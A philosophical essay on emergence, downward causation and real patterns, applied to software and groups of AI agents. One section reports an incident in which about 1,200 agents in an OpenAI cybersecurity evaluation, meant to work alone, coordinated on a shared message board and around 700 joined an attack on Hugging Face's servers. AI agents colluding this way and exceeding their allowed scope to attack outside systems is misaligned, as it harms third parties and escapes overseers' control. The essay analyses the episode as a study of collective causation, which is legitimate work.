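The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that an organisation responds to events according to internal structures left by its past decisions, so the same tax reform may affect two firms differently. He thought outsiders could never know enough about those structures to predict the effect. Lohse replies that researchers can study an organisation's history, interview its staff and read its internal guidelines. They cannot see into people's minds, but they can still make rough predictions from behaviour, social roles and patterns found in similar organisations.

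A Q-learning program or an agent with a long record also responds according to its past, so Luhmann's description fits it well. But an engineer with access to the program can read the Q-table or the record directly. Luhmann's argument is therefore weaker for programs than for people, except where a rival keeps its programs secret.

Another argument appeals to chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Lohse discusses the example of the November 1989 press conference at which an East German official's improvised answer led to the opening of the Berlin Wall. He accepts that chaos would be an insurmountable barrier for human researchers, who can never measure the state of a society with perfect precision. But he objects that an anecdote does not establish chaos in the mathematical sense. For that, researchers need a model that shows sensitivity to arbitrarily small differences,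 and data good enough to test it. They often cannot say where a social system ends or which variables describe it, and economists still dispute whether stock markets are chaotic.

Programs may well be just as sensitive to small differences, as the 80 answers to one request suggest. But a digital state has a finite number of bits, so an engineer can copy it exactly. Given the same inputs and execution order, the copy will do what the original did, however sensitive the system is. Chaos therefore limits prediction only when some of this information is missing.

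The remaining argument applies Broad's idea to organisations, suggesting that people might be able to learn the laws connecting individuals to some kinds of organisation only by observing those organisations. Lohse considers this coherent but unsupported. Broad's claim about chemistry was persuasive because chemists already knew a great deal about the elements and still could not predict their compounds. Social scientists know far less about how individuals behave, so their failure to predict an organisation may only reflect that ignorance.

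Lohse counts computer simulations as predictions, since they can show what will happen before it does. His example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households end up in separate neighbourhoods even though they mind only when a large majority of their neighbours are of the other type. He concedes that someone could call such patterns strongly emergent on the grounds that nobody can deduce them from the individual rules. The concession seems unnecessary, because running the model is a deduction from those rules and the starting positions.

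Lohse also accepts a weaker kind of prediction than the argument from the code relies on. He thinks a rough forecast that does better than chance is enough to refute a claim of unpredictability in principle, whereas an analyst with a program's full micro-description can work out its exact state at any step. He is correspondingly more cautious about societies, and leaves open that researchers may one day find chaotic ones or laws of the kind Broad described. The social case is hard to settle because of ignorance that is mostly absent for programs, since engineers already have the rules of the parts and the rules that connect them. Where people trade alongside the programs, their decisions are inputs, and any strong emergence in human society would enter through them.

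## Whether the collective can cause what its members do

People often explain what one member of a group does by the state of the whole group. A driver is late because of a traffic jam, and a newcomer shakes hands because that is the custom. The social scientist Donald Campbell named this kind of influence "downward causation" in 1974. It seems to occur among AI agents too. Suppose several agents share a message board and regularly mark messages with the word HOLD to get others to leave a file alone. A new agent reads the board and starts using the marker as well. It is natural to say that it did so because of the convention, though it read only some messages, which its code and weights turned into its reply.

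### Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument

Kim's argument was originally about the mind. If activity in the brain is enough to move an arm, it is hard to see what is left for a thought to do. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out the version in Kim's 2005 book, *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, as three premises. For the message board they become:

1. Supervenience: the convention cannot change unless some message changes.
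2. Closure: the agent's act has a sufficient cause at the micro level, namely the exact messages it read, together with its weights, its code and any random draws.
3. Exclusion: an effect that has a sufficient cause has no other, separate cause, unless it is overdetermined.

An effect is overdetermined if it has two independent causes, each of which would have been enough to produce it, as when two guards press two stop buttons at the same moment. It would be odd if every act that follows a convention were a coincidence of this kind.

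The argument also assumes that the convention is distinct from the messages, which seems plausible because different messages could have made up the same convention. It then follows that the messages, not the convention, caused the agent's act. Kim's own solution was that a mental state can cause something physical only if it *is* a physical state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes the argument as the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism, which holds that behaviour has a sufficient physical cause and a distinct mental one.

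*Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) points out that this problem appears in any system with levels of abstraction, not only in minds, because supervenience only means that the higher-level state is a function of the lower-level one. Closure is especially hard to deny in software, since the code and the inputs determine everything an agent does. Most replies therefore reject either the exclusion premise or the assumption that the convention and the messages are competing causes.

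### Waves, traffic jams and glider guns

Bedau denies that a collective and its members are rival causes. A wave that demolishes a sandcastle also dislodges a particular grain at the top, without breaking the laws of physics. He argues that weakly emergent causes work the same way. In the Game of Life, one kind of glider gun fires a glider every 46 steps, so a cell in the gliders' path is repeatedly alive for four steps and then dead for 42. The gun causes this rhythm, but it consists of cells that follow the ordinary rule, so its influence is their combined influence.

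Downward causation can also seem circular, since the whole would have to alter the parts that make it up. Bedau replies that the influence takes time, so a macro cause can change the conditions for its later survival but not the conditions it arose from. Suppose every agent on the board reads the latest ten messages and uses the marker if at least six of them do. If six use it now, the next message will too. Each new message replaces the oldest of the ten, so the count never falls, and after ten more messages all ten use the marker. At each step the convention affects the next message, not the ten it currently consists of.

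This removes the circularity but is a weaker answer to Kim. Bedau treats it as uncontroversial that waves and traffic jams cause things, but the exclusion premise, if true, threatens that claim too. If the convention is only the messages acting together, Bedau has accepted something close to Kim's own solution.

The remaining question is whether mentioning the convention adds anything to a list of the messages. Bedau thinks a macro explanation sometimes adds something. If a transit strike pushes traffic above a critical density, everyone in an office arrives late, and they would have been late even if different cars had been on the road. A list of the cars that blocked each driver leaves this out. But an irregular jumble of cells might happen to emit six gliders in a row without containing a glider gun, and then the only explanation for the gliders is the history of the individual cells.

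Humphreys's own answer to Kim, fusion, does not help here, because the messages are still on the board when the agent reads them.

### Causes with the right amount of detail

The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, retell his example of a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. The pigeon pecks when shown a crimson target. The target's being crimson is sufficient for the peck, but calling that the cause would suggest that the pigeon ignores scarlet targets, so it is better to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was red.

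Yablo based this on the relation between a determinable, such as red, and its determinates, such as crimson. *Crimson brain, red mind* objects that mental and physical states do not stand in that relation. One reason is that a property cannot be a determinate of more than one determinable. Conventions seem to face the same difficulty. If seven of ten messages on a board use the marker, then "at least six use it" and "an odd number use it" are both true of the board, and neither property is a more specific version of the other.

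On James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, X causes Y, roughly, if an experimenter could change Y by changing X. Woodward discussed recordings that Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech made from single neurons in monkeys. Their program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5 per cent of the time. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average. If the sequence changes but the monkey's intention does not, the reach stays the same, which suggests that the intention, rather than the particular sequence, causes the reach.

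Nobody can change a convention while keeping every message the same. Woodward does not count this as an objection to treating the convention as a cause, because it makes no sense to hold fixed the things a variable consists of. He asks whether changing the convention has a definite effect. With seven markers on the board, an experimenter can break the convention by removing any two. There are 21 ways to do this, and under the six-of-ten rule the agent stops using the marker in all 21. Woodward later wrote that proportionality permits coarse descriptions without requiring them, so his account leaves room for the detailed messages to count as causes too.

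### Ten messages and two rules

List and Menzies go further and argue that a macro cause can exclude a micro cause. They say that F makes a difference to G if F passes two tests, which we can call the presence test and the absence test:

- Presence: in all the closest situations in which F is present, G is present.
- Absence: in all the closest situations in which F is absent, G is absent.

Each of the ten messages either uses the marker or does not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements. Of these, 210 contain exactly six markers, 120 contain seven, 45 contain eight, 10 contain nine, and one contains ten. Under the six-of-ten rule, 386 arrangements lead the agent to comply with the convention, and the other 638 do not.

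Suppose the agent has read ten messages, seven of them with the marker, and complied. The convention passes both tests, because the agent complies whenever at least six messages use the marker and never otherwise. The exact arrangement of markers passes the presence test but fails the absence test. Its closest alternatives are the ten arrangements that differ from it in one message. Seven of those have six markers and three have eight, so the agent would have complied after any of them.

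The convention is therefore a cause of the agent's act, and the exact arrangement is not. List and Menzies call this "downwards exclusion", which occurs when the effect does not depend on exactly how the cause is realised. The result is the same even if only six messages use the marker, because only six of the ten closest alternatives would then stop the agent, and the absence test requires all ten to do so.

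Under a different rule, one of the ten messages comes from a coordinator, and the agent uses the marker exactly when the coordinator does, whatever the other nine messages contain. The board again has seven markers, including the coordinator's. The convention now fails the absence test, because in 15 of the 21 ways to remove two markers, the coordinator's marker remains and the agent still complies. The convention can also be in force without affecting the agent, because the coordinator does not use the marker in 130 of the 386 arrangements where the convention is in force. The coordinator's message passes both tests.

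| Possible cause of the agent's act | Six-of-ten rule | Coordinator rule |
|---|---|---|
| At least six messages use the marker | Cause | Not a cause |
| The coordinator's message uses the marker | Not a cause | Cause |
| The exact arrangement of all ten messages | Not a cause | Not a cause |

List and Menzies use "upwards exclusion" for cases in which a micro cause excludes a macro property that it realises. The coordinator rule does not strictly fit this definition, because one message does not realise a convention. A strict case would be an agent that complies only after one exact arrangement of the ten messages. The convention would then be too broad to be the cause, since other arrangements could realise it without making the agent comply.

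Kim considered the exclusion principle "virtually an analytic truth", but on this account whether it is true depends on the system. To find out whether a convention or a coordinator causes an agent's behavior, an engineer has to learn which changes the agent responds to, because the messages on the board can be identical in both cases.

Jäger (2021) raises two objections in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*. In his pigeon example, scientists draw from a box that contains only a crimson disk and a blue one. If they had not drawn the crimson disk, they would have drawn the blue one, and the pigeon would not have pecked. "Crimson" therefore passes the absence test, although it is as needlessly specific as before. The same happens if a tester prepares one transcript with seven markers and one with none, and tosses a coin to choose between them. The only alternative to the exact arrangement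 of seven markers is then no markers, so List and Menzies have to count both the arrangement and the convention as causes.

Jäger's remedy is to ask whether the effect required the detail. The agent would still have complied if the tester had arranged the seven markers differently, so the exact arrangement was not required. (He has to leave out artificial "either-or" properties. The pigeon also pecks at worms, so "red or with a worm attached" would otherwise disqualify "red".) His version still allows high-level causes such as the convention, but it restores the exclusion principle, so when the convention is the cause, the arrangement is not.

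The other objection is about which situations count as closest. In David Lewis's standard theory, nothing is as close to the actual situation as that situation itself. If so, any F and G that both actually occur pass the presence test automatically. List and Menzies therefore let other situations count as equally close, but Jäger objects that they do not explain which ones. In the password case, the convention passes the presence test if only the actual board counts as closest, since the agent did comply, but fails if boards with one changed message count too. The result in the coordinator example does not depend on this choice, because the convention fails the absence test there.

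Kim could reply that this is irrelevant, because he thinks of a cause as something that produces its effect, and in that sense the text of the messages is the only cause. But someone who wants to predict or change what an agent does needs to know what makes a difference to it. Conventions can be causes in that sense, and the six-of-ten rule shows that they can be even when the micro-level explanation is complete.

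### Programs and transistors

The cosmologist George Ellis has long argued that top-down causation is common, and computers are one of his main examples. Engineers can store the same program in many physical forms, yet the program determines which transistors switch and when. In *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020), Ellis supports such claims with interventions. If changing something at a higher level changes something at a lower level, then causation runs downward. By this test he is clearly right about computers, since editing the multiplier in a pricing program changes the currents in the chip.

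The exclusion argument still applies, because the program inside the machine is itself a pattern of electric charges, and those charges, the wiring and the incoming signals are enough to produce every later current. Ellis maintains that in engineering and biology only several levels taken together are causally closed, so physics by itself is incomplete. A physical description of the chip alone leaves out the owner's edit, but one that includes the owner's keystrokes as inputs covers it. The example therefore does not show that anything non-physical has intervened.

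Butterfield (2012) gives a more sympathetic reading in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*. He redescribes four of Ellis's five types of top-down causation in terms of two levels of dynamics. The levels "mesh" if the present macro-state alone always fixes the next one. Under the six-of-ten rule, "in force" meshes, because a convention in force now will still be in force after the next message. The exact number of markers does not mesh, because if it is seven now, it will be seven again if the oldest message used the marker and eight if it did not. Ellis presupposes meshing in his account of top-down causation, though Butterfield stresses that a failure to mesh need not be mysterious.

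Butterfield accepts List and Menzies's defence of top-down causation, but he does not think it counts against reduction. Many philosophers have argued that a property with many different realisations cannot be reduced to any of them. Following Elliott Sober, Butterfield replies that such a property can still be defined by a long list of its realisations joined by "or". One could define the convention by listing its 386 arrangements and deduce from the list that the agent complies. Both views seem right for software. The convention makes a difference to the agent, and this follows from the agent's rule. Butterfield adds that his formal framework does not capture everything in Ellis's account, so he does not intend it as a refutation.

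### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation formed a much larger social order than the one in these examples. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and around 700 took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside investigators, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) uses their findings to argue that the collective order came to constrain the agents that had created it.

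The agents developed conventions that no experimenter had supplied for identifying themselves, addressing messages and claiming shared resources. They used words such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" to coordinate. According to Grinbaum, such a marker gained authority because agents saw others using it and adopted it themselves, which made it more stable for the next agent that read it.

The agents also took on roles. The one that helped set up the main board later passed its accumulated work to another, which became an important coordinator and assigned many tasks. This coordinator aimed to delegate rather than control everything, and the agents it assigned work to often delegated in turn. Other agents coordinated too, and one of them led most of the Hugging Face work. When an agent's run ended, others could take over its projects, and the conventions stayed in use.

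Some agents also made commitments that went against their own tasks. They took part in experiments that risked ending their runs, to produce information for the others. One, named KAM1196A, promised to join such an experiment and wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning. It then tried to delay, but after another agent asked it to "please honor commit", its reasoning ended with "We'll honor".

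Grinbaum calls this pattern "self-transcendence", a concept he takes from Jean-Pierre Dupuy. Agents produce an order by interacting, and that order then becomes part of their environment, where it constrains them or gives them reasons. He distinguishes the message board, which only stores text, from "the Board", the social entity that arose through its use. The Board persists when its members change and contains different roles, and agents treat its prescriptions as reasons to act. He compares it to queues and markets, which exist only through what individuals do but still constrain them.

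Grinbaum explicitly denies that the Board has to be irreducible to the agents. The six-of-ten rule is a small version of the same loop. After ten new messages, none of the original ones is still in view, but every agent goes on complying. Grinbaum writes that a "single-agent explanation of behavior is always incomplete", because an investigator also has to know about commitments and assignments that came from others. This is true of a description of one agent in isolation. The full micro-description contains all of those messages, so it supports his claim about self-transcendence and leaves no strong emergence to explain.

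It is harder to show that the Board, rather than particular messages, caused what an agent did. KAM1196A received a reminder from one other agent. It might have responded the same way to a reminder from anyone, because agents on the board generally kept their commitments, or it might have responded only to that sender. It might even have kept its promise without any group convention, since, as Grinbaum notes, the agents had learned words like "commitment" and "veto" from human text. An investigator cannot tell from the log alone which explanation is right, but could find out by rerunning the agent with a different sender, or with the group's earlier commitments deleted from its record.

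The agents' stated reasons cannot settle the question either. Language models sometimes give explanations that do not match what produced their answers, so Grinbaum treats the written reasoning as a record of the reasons agents gave rather than a reliable report of causes. The reasons also vary. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes an agent that decided to sacrifice its run because its utility was "maybe already near zero". Taken at face value, this reason is a calculation that the agent had little to lose rather than obedience to the collective.

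The evidence as a whole is also in some doubt. The investigators had roughly 1,300 long transcripts, too many to read in full, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI systems, which Axios reports sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. The exchanges Grinbaum quotes were checked against the logs, so they are good evidence that agents wrote such things. But he acknowledges that nobody knows how representative they are, so it is risky to infer how strongly the conventions constrained a typical agent.

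### When a group counts as an agent

A collective that influences its members need not be an agent with goals of its own. Grinbaum does not claim that the Board meets all the usual conditions for group agency. Its membership kept changing, and it had no single procedure for making decisions. Under the test proposed in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, May 2026), a group is a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts its behaviour. The test does not depend on how the group is organised or what its members think of one another.

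To make this precise, they use causal games, which are diagrams of how decisions, chance events and payoffs affect one another. Each decision follows a policy, and the policy's context consists of everyone else's policies and the workings of the environment. In the main version, something is an agent with utility function *U* if, in every context *c*, it adopts a policy *π* such that

E[*U* | *π*, *c*] ≥ E[*U* | *π*′, *c*] for every alternative policy *π*′.

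Something is an agent if no other policy would give it a higher expected utility. This condition alone is too weak, because if the utility *U* is the same whatever happens, every policy is equally good and anything is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two contexts. A group is a collective agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with one agent faithfully represents the detailed model.

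Their main example is actor-critic learning, a common method for training AI systems. One component, the actor, chooses actions, and the other, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained to choose the action with the highest prediction and the critic is trained to predict accurately, so neither is trained to get the most reward. Suppose action A brings a reward of 3 and action B brings 5. If the critic predicts both correctly, the actor chooses B. If the reward for A rises to 6 and the critic revises its prediction, the actor switches to A. Together, they behave like a single agent trying to get the most reward.

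However, the actor and critic do not always settle on the better action. If A gives a reward of 3 and B gives 5, but the critic predicts 3 for A and only 2 for B, the actor will keep choosing A. The critic then gets no data on B, and its predictions for the chosen action stay correct. The pair is stuck with the lower reward because neither component can do better by changing its own policy alone. Whether a group is a collective agent can therefore depend on what kind of rationality its members have. Jørgensen and colleagues show that collective agency can be absent if members merely respond as well as possible to one another, yet present under other definitions of rationality.

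The six-of-ten agents fall short for the simpler reason that they use the marker whenever enough others have used it, whether it helps them, has no effect or ruins their work. Because their policy is the same in every context, the group is at most a trivial agent, even though its convention makes a difference to what every member does. The OpenAI agents were far more flexible, so as a group they might be more than a trivial agent. Finding out would take further experiments to establish how their joint behaviour would have changed if different outcomes had been worth pursuing.

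## Patterns, compression and the role of the observer

Jørgensen and colleagues call a group an agent if a simpler description, which treats the group as one agent instead of many, predicts what the group does. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett applied a similar standard to beliefs. People predict one another fairly well in terms of beliefs, and he thought this success makes beliefs as real as other patterns, even if the brain has no separate part for each one. To defend this view, he needed a general test for when a pattern is real.

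### Dennett's bar codes

Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is more efficient than a bit map, which lists every item. The pattern is real even if nobody has found that description.

His example is a set of six images, labelled A to F, all made by one process. Each shows the same row of black bars, with a different share of the dots changed by random noise. If an image has 900 dots, its bit map takes 900 bits. The description "ten black, ten white, and so on" is much shorter but gets every changed dot wrong, so an exact copy also needs a list of exceptions. Giving the position of one dot takes ten bits. Nine exceptions therefore take only 90 bits, but ninety take 900, which saves nothing over the bit map. A more efficient code can list the same ninety exceptions in about 420 bits, so the pattern was still real and the first code was a poor one. If noise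 changes a quarter of the dots, the best code needs about 730 bits. If it changes half of them, the exceptions take all 900 bits and the bar pattern is lost.

Real compression software behaves much the same way. In an article by Tyler Millhouse on the site Geometry Matters, six 65-kilobyte images, each noisier than the last, shrink to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

People can also leave out the exceptions. "A bar code with 10 per cent noise" is a very short description, but one dot in ten will be wrong. Dennett saw this as a trade-off between brevity and accuracy, so the better choice depends on how much the mistakes matter.

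High-level models normally leave out detail, which is a problem for the compression test. Nobody can rebuild an exchange's log of orders from the statement that prices rose by 2 per cent, and a description that added all the missing orders might be no shorter than the log itself. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists undermines Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed versions of low-level behaviour. A defender of the test could reply that such models compress only the part of the data that somebody wants to predict.

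James Ladyman and Don Ross put prediction first, requiring a real pattern to extend to unobserved cases. They count the computing time that a description needs as well as its length. In the street of discounting shops, the short description "apply the rule for 10,000 days" takes a long time to carry out. They also require a real pattern to be indispensable. The sum of a book's price and the temperature in Paris may be predictable, but anyone can predict it by following the two separately, so it adds nothing to a list of what exists. The philosophers Suñé and Martínez argue that Ladyman and Ross's definition fails to guarantee indispensability. They propose a simpler one based on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data when the computer already has certain other data.

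### From pasts to causal states

Each of Dennett's images is a single set of data, and listing its random dots takes a long description. A process that keeps producing data is easier to describe. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* gives the example of coin tossing, which can be modeled by tossing a coin. Computational mechanics, developed by the physicist James Crutchfield and others, uses this idea to find the smallest model that predicts a process as well as its whole past does.

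Suppose that one of two shops offers a discount each day, and an observer writes 1 for shop A and 0 for shop B. B never discounts two days running, so a 0 is always followed by a 1. After A discounts, a coin toss decides which shop is next. A typical record is 1101011101. Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield (2009), in *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes*, call this the Golden Mean Process because the number of possible records (2 for one day, then 3, 5, 8 and so on) grows each day by a factor that approaches the golden ratio.

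The analyst begins by grouping pasts. Two pasts belong together if they give the same forecast for every possible future, however long:

P(future | past) = P(future | other past)

Each such group is a causal state. This process has two, which we can call "open" and "forced". Records that end in 1 belong to the open state, because a coin flip determines whether A discounts next, whatever happened earlier. Records that end in 0 belong to the forced state, because A is certain to discount next.

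When the state is open, half the time A discounts and the state stays open, and half the time B discounts and the state becomes forced. When the state is forced, A always discounts and the state becomes open again. The states and these probabilities make up the process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine), its smallest predictive model. Since half of all open days lead to a forced one, there are half as many forced days as open ones, so in the long run 2/3 of days are open and 1/3 are forced.

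Three quantities follow:

- Statistical complexity is the average information needed to record the current state: −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.918 bits.
- The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who knows the state: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.667 bits.
- Excess entropy is the information that the past gives about the future. Someone who knows only that A discounts on two days out of three has 0.918 bits of uncertainty about tomorrow. Knowing the past cuts this to 0.667, so the excess entropy is about 0.25 bits. (This subtraction works because only the last symbol matters here.)

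So the machine has to store 0.918 bits to make 0.25 bits' worth of predictions. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) describes such a process as hiding much of its state information from an observer. If B discounts tomorrow, today's state must be open, but if A does, today's state is equally likely to be open or forced, and no later event will settle which.

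The following table compares four processes. In the Even Process, which Mahoney and colleagues also analyse, runs of 1s always have an even length.

| Process | Causal states | Statistical complexity | Entropy rate | Excess entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict alternation (0101...) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Golden Mean | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.252 |
| Even | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.918 |

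A fair coin is as unpredictable as a two-symbol process can be, but it has no complexity, because every sequence of past flips gives the same forecast. This result is sensible if noise shouldn't count as emergence.

### Predicting the whole more efficiently than the parts

The statistician Cosma Shalizi uses these ideas to define emergence in the online notebook entry *Emergent Properties*. One set of variables emerges from another if it is a function of the other and can be predicted more efficiently. A natural measure of efficiency is excess entropy divided by statistical complexity, which gives the predictive information a process offers per bit of memory. For the Golden Mean Process, this ratio is 0.252/0.918, or 27 per cent.

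Now suppose that one of the two shops discounts every second day, and the same rule as before decides which. A full description of the market must include whether there was a discount yesterday and which shop discounted last. Its complexity is 1 + 0.918 = 1.918 bits, its excess entropy is 1 + 0.252 = 1.252 bits, and its efficiency is 65 per cent. Someone who records only the number of discounts each day sees 1, 0, 1, 0. The complexity and excess entropy of this sequence are both one bit, so its efficiency is 100 per cent, and the number of discounts therefore emerges from the shops' behaviour.

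Shalizi reports that he proved in his dissertation that, for a simple ideal gas, thermodynamics emerges in this sense from the motion of molecules. The criterion is objective and doesn't depend on surprise. But a variable can score well by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. For example, a customer can't use the number of discounts to work out which shop will be cheaper tomorrow.

### Macro processes that run like software

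In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask whether a macro process depends on anything below its own level. When a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, whatever the electrons in the transistors are doing. Rosas and colleagues call a macro process software-like if it is independent of the levels below it in the same way.

To test for it, they build two machines that predict the future of the macro process. One groups the past values of the macro process itself, and the other groups the complete micro pasts. If both machines have the same states, the micro details make no difference, and the macro process is "causally closed". Rosas and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a condition on information, where I is the number of bits that one thing gives about another:

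I(macro past; macro future) = I(micro past; macro future)

The number of discounts passes the test, because knowing who discounted yesterday does not help predict how many shops will discount tomorrow. Causal closure also means an analyst can build the macro machine by merging states of the micro machine. The full market has four causal states, and ignoring which shop discounted last merges them into two.

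One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers, and the same mathematics would describe customers who move between two shops. Suppose there are 40 customers, 10 of them at shop A. Each day one customer, chosen at random, reconsiders and switches shops with probability 1/2. The number at A falls with probability 12.5 per cent and rises with probability 37.5 per cent, whoever the ten are, so the number is causally closed. Now suppose one restless customer is chosen on half of all days. The number is no longer causally closed, because the probability that it falls is 31 per cent if she is at A and 6 per cent if she is at B.

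Populations of language-model agents probably resemble the second market. In Ashery and colleagues' naming game, an agent's next choice depended on its last five games, so two populations with the same share of agents using M could develop differently. When the macro process is closed, the practical benefits are large. Rosas and colleagues cite a model of refugees moving between camps in which, under certain conditions, the number of people in each camp is closed. Researchers can then simulate those numbers exactly without tracking individuals, and the computation required depends mainly on the number of camps.

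A closed process can still be uninteresting. Pure noise is closed, and so is a quantity that can take only one value. Rosas and colleagues therefore call a process trivial if its machine has only one state. Their method requires the analyst to estimate machines that can be enormous for real systems. Unless the analyst observes the whole micro process, the machines show only what predicts the macro process, which may differ from what causes it.

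### Emergence without surprise

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, object that whether something is "novel" or "unexpected" is a matter of individual judgment. Their basic requirement is that the macro description "commutes" with time. An analyst who runs the micro system forward and then summarises it must get the same result as one who summarises it first and then applies a macro rule. (Butterfield's "meshing" levels meet the same requirement.) Carroll and Parola then sort cases by how the summary relates to the parts:

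| Type | What distinguishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The micro description need not have parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| 1a, direct | Macro parts consist of nearby micro parts, by a short formula | The pressure of a gas |
| 1b, incompressible | As 1a, but the summary needs a long list of cases | Gliders in the Game of Life |
| 2, nonlocal | Macro features depend on widely scattered parts | A treaty between countries |
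| 3, augmented | The macro description has ingredients the micro one lacks | Consciousness, on some views |

Types 0 to 2 are kinds of weak emergence, and type 3 is close to strong emergence. The distinction between 1a and 1b replaces surprise with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that turns micro states into macro states. A convention on a message board looks like type 2 because it belongs to no particular group of agents. But the six-of-ten rule is a short formula, so a property can be spread across a population and still be simple to define.

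Type 2 also allows micro laws that take effect only in special global arrangements, like the "configurational" laws that Chalmers described. The whole might then seem to act on its parts, but Carroll and Parola call this "counterfeit" downward causation because the micro laws still determine everything.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) also make a shorter description the minimum requirement for emergence. A system has emergent properties if a few coarse variables can predict it and "screen off" the details, as unemployment and interest rates help economists to forecast a recession without following every worker. They do not require sudden improvement, but they expect at least some of five typical signs: reorganisation as the system grows, abrupt transitions, compressed internal representations, new basic units for encoding regularities, and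 the use of what was learned on one task to solve another.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts with simple rules produce complicated behaviour, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which the complexity comes from the environment. Language models belong to the second kind, because training adjusts every component to fit a huge body of text. Training may therefore have built a new ability piece by piece. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone is not enough evidence of emergence, and that researchers must find the coarse variables inside the network. Their most promising case is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, though a later study found something more like a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

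The same caution applies to groups of agents. A population might use the word HOLD to reserve files, and a short description of the population may work well even if every agent simply learned this habit from the same text.

### What the observer chooses

All these accounts require someone to choose the macro-variables, so a critic may suspect that the observer partly creates the patterns. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) includes the observer in its classification, on the grounds that behaviour can be unexpected only if someone judges it.

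The patterns an observer finds depend partly on how often she looks and how precisely she measures. If the two shops discount every second day and an inspector also visits every second day, she finds a discount on every visit or on none. If she came every third day, she would notice the alternation. Similarly, prices that differ by a cent usually look identical to someone who rounds to the nearest dollar.

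Remembering more days does not always improve prediction. Suppose the discounts follow the Even Process, and an inspector who remembers ten days has seen A discount on all of them. She cannot tell whether the current run's length is odd or even, so she does not know whether B might discount tomorrow. Remembering a hundred days would fail in the same way during a run longer than that. A colleague who remembers only whether the run's length is odd or even, a single yes or no, predicts as well as anyone can.

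An observer's ability to find a pattern also depends on computing power. Suppose a program picks a million discounts using a good random-number formula and a secret starting number. A short program can reproduce all of them, so they contain a real pattern by Dennett's test. But an inspector without the starting number could not, in practice, tell them from coin tosses. No general method can find the shortest description of every dataset, although Carroll and Parola note that approximations are possible.

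But choosing a variable doesn't determine whether it will predict anything. The inspector can decide to count customers, but if one customer is restless, her count will leave out something that matters. Carroll and Parola use this point to defend real patterns. Most ways of discarding information make prediction impossible, so an analyst who discards nearly everything and can still predict has learned something about the micro system. There are 52 ways to group five micro states into macro states and 115,975 ways to group ten, and an analyst cannot make a grouping closed just by choosing it. The pattern depends on the choice of variables, as the shortest route depends on the destination, but people can still be wrong about either.

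The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a stricter standard. As Dennett describes it, a pattern that we see through noise tells us about reality only if some hidden process contains it in pure form. A bar code meets this standard if the printer has a clean copy in its memory. Collective patterns in software often don't. In the two-shop market, for example, nobody wrote the growth rate of 12.5 per cent a round into either program. Fodor's standard seems too strict for such systems, since the growth is as dependable as anything the programmers wrote. Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data without either being mistaken.

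### A canvas with no common picture

Interaction does not always produce a collective pattern. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) reports preliminary experiments with the Poietic Generator, a shared canvas that he first built for people in 1986. Each participant controls one square, now 20 by 20 pixels, and sees the whole canvas. Nobody sets a theme. In one kindergarten session, a child drew a house and the others copied it, filling the canvas with nearly identical houses. One house, an instruction to repeat it and a list of small differences would describe most of that picture.

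When Auber gave the canvas to 25 language-model agents and asked them to do something together, each produced its own elaborate picture and a sophisticated justification for it. The result was a collage in which each square had a pattern in Dennett's sense, but Auber saw nothing simple that extended across the canvas. He thinks people simplify because they cannot keep a complicated image in mind, and that the agents, with no limit on their descriptions, had no reason to. He also suggests that wordy agents benefit the companies that sell computation, but the experiment does not test this.

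In the second phase, nine agents had a word limit, and any agent that could not describe the collective forms within it had to imitate a neighbour. The boundaries between squares began to disappear and simpler shared forms spread. This fits Auber's explanation, but the instruction to imitate would have produced some convergence anyway, and the group was much smaller. A better test would impose the word limit without that instruction.

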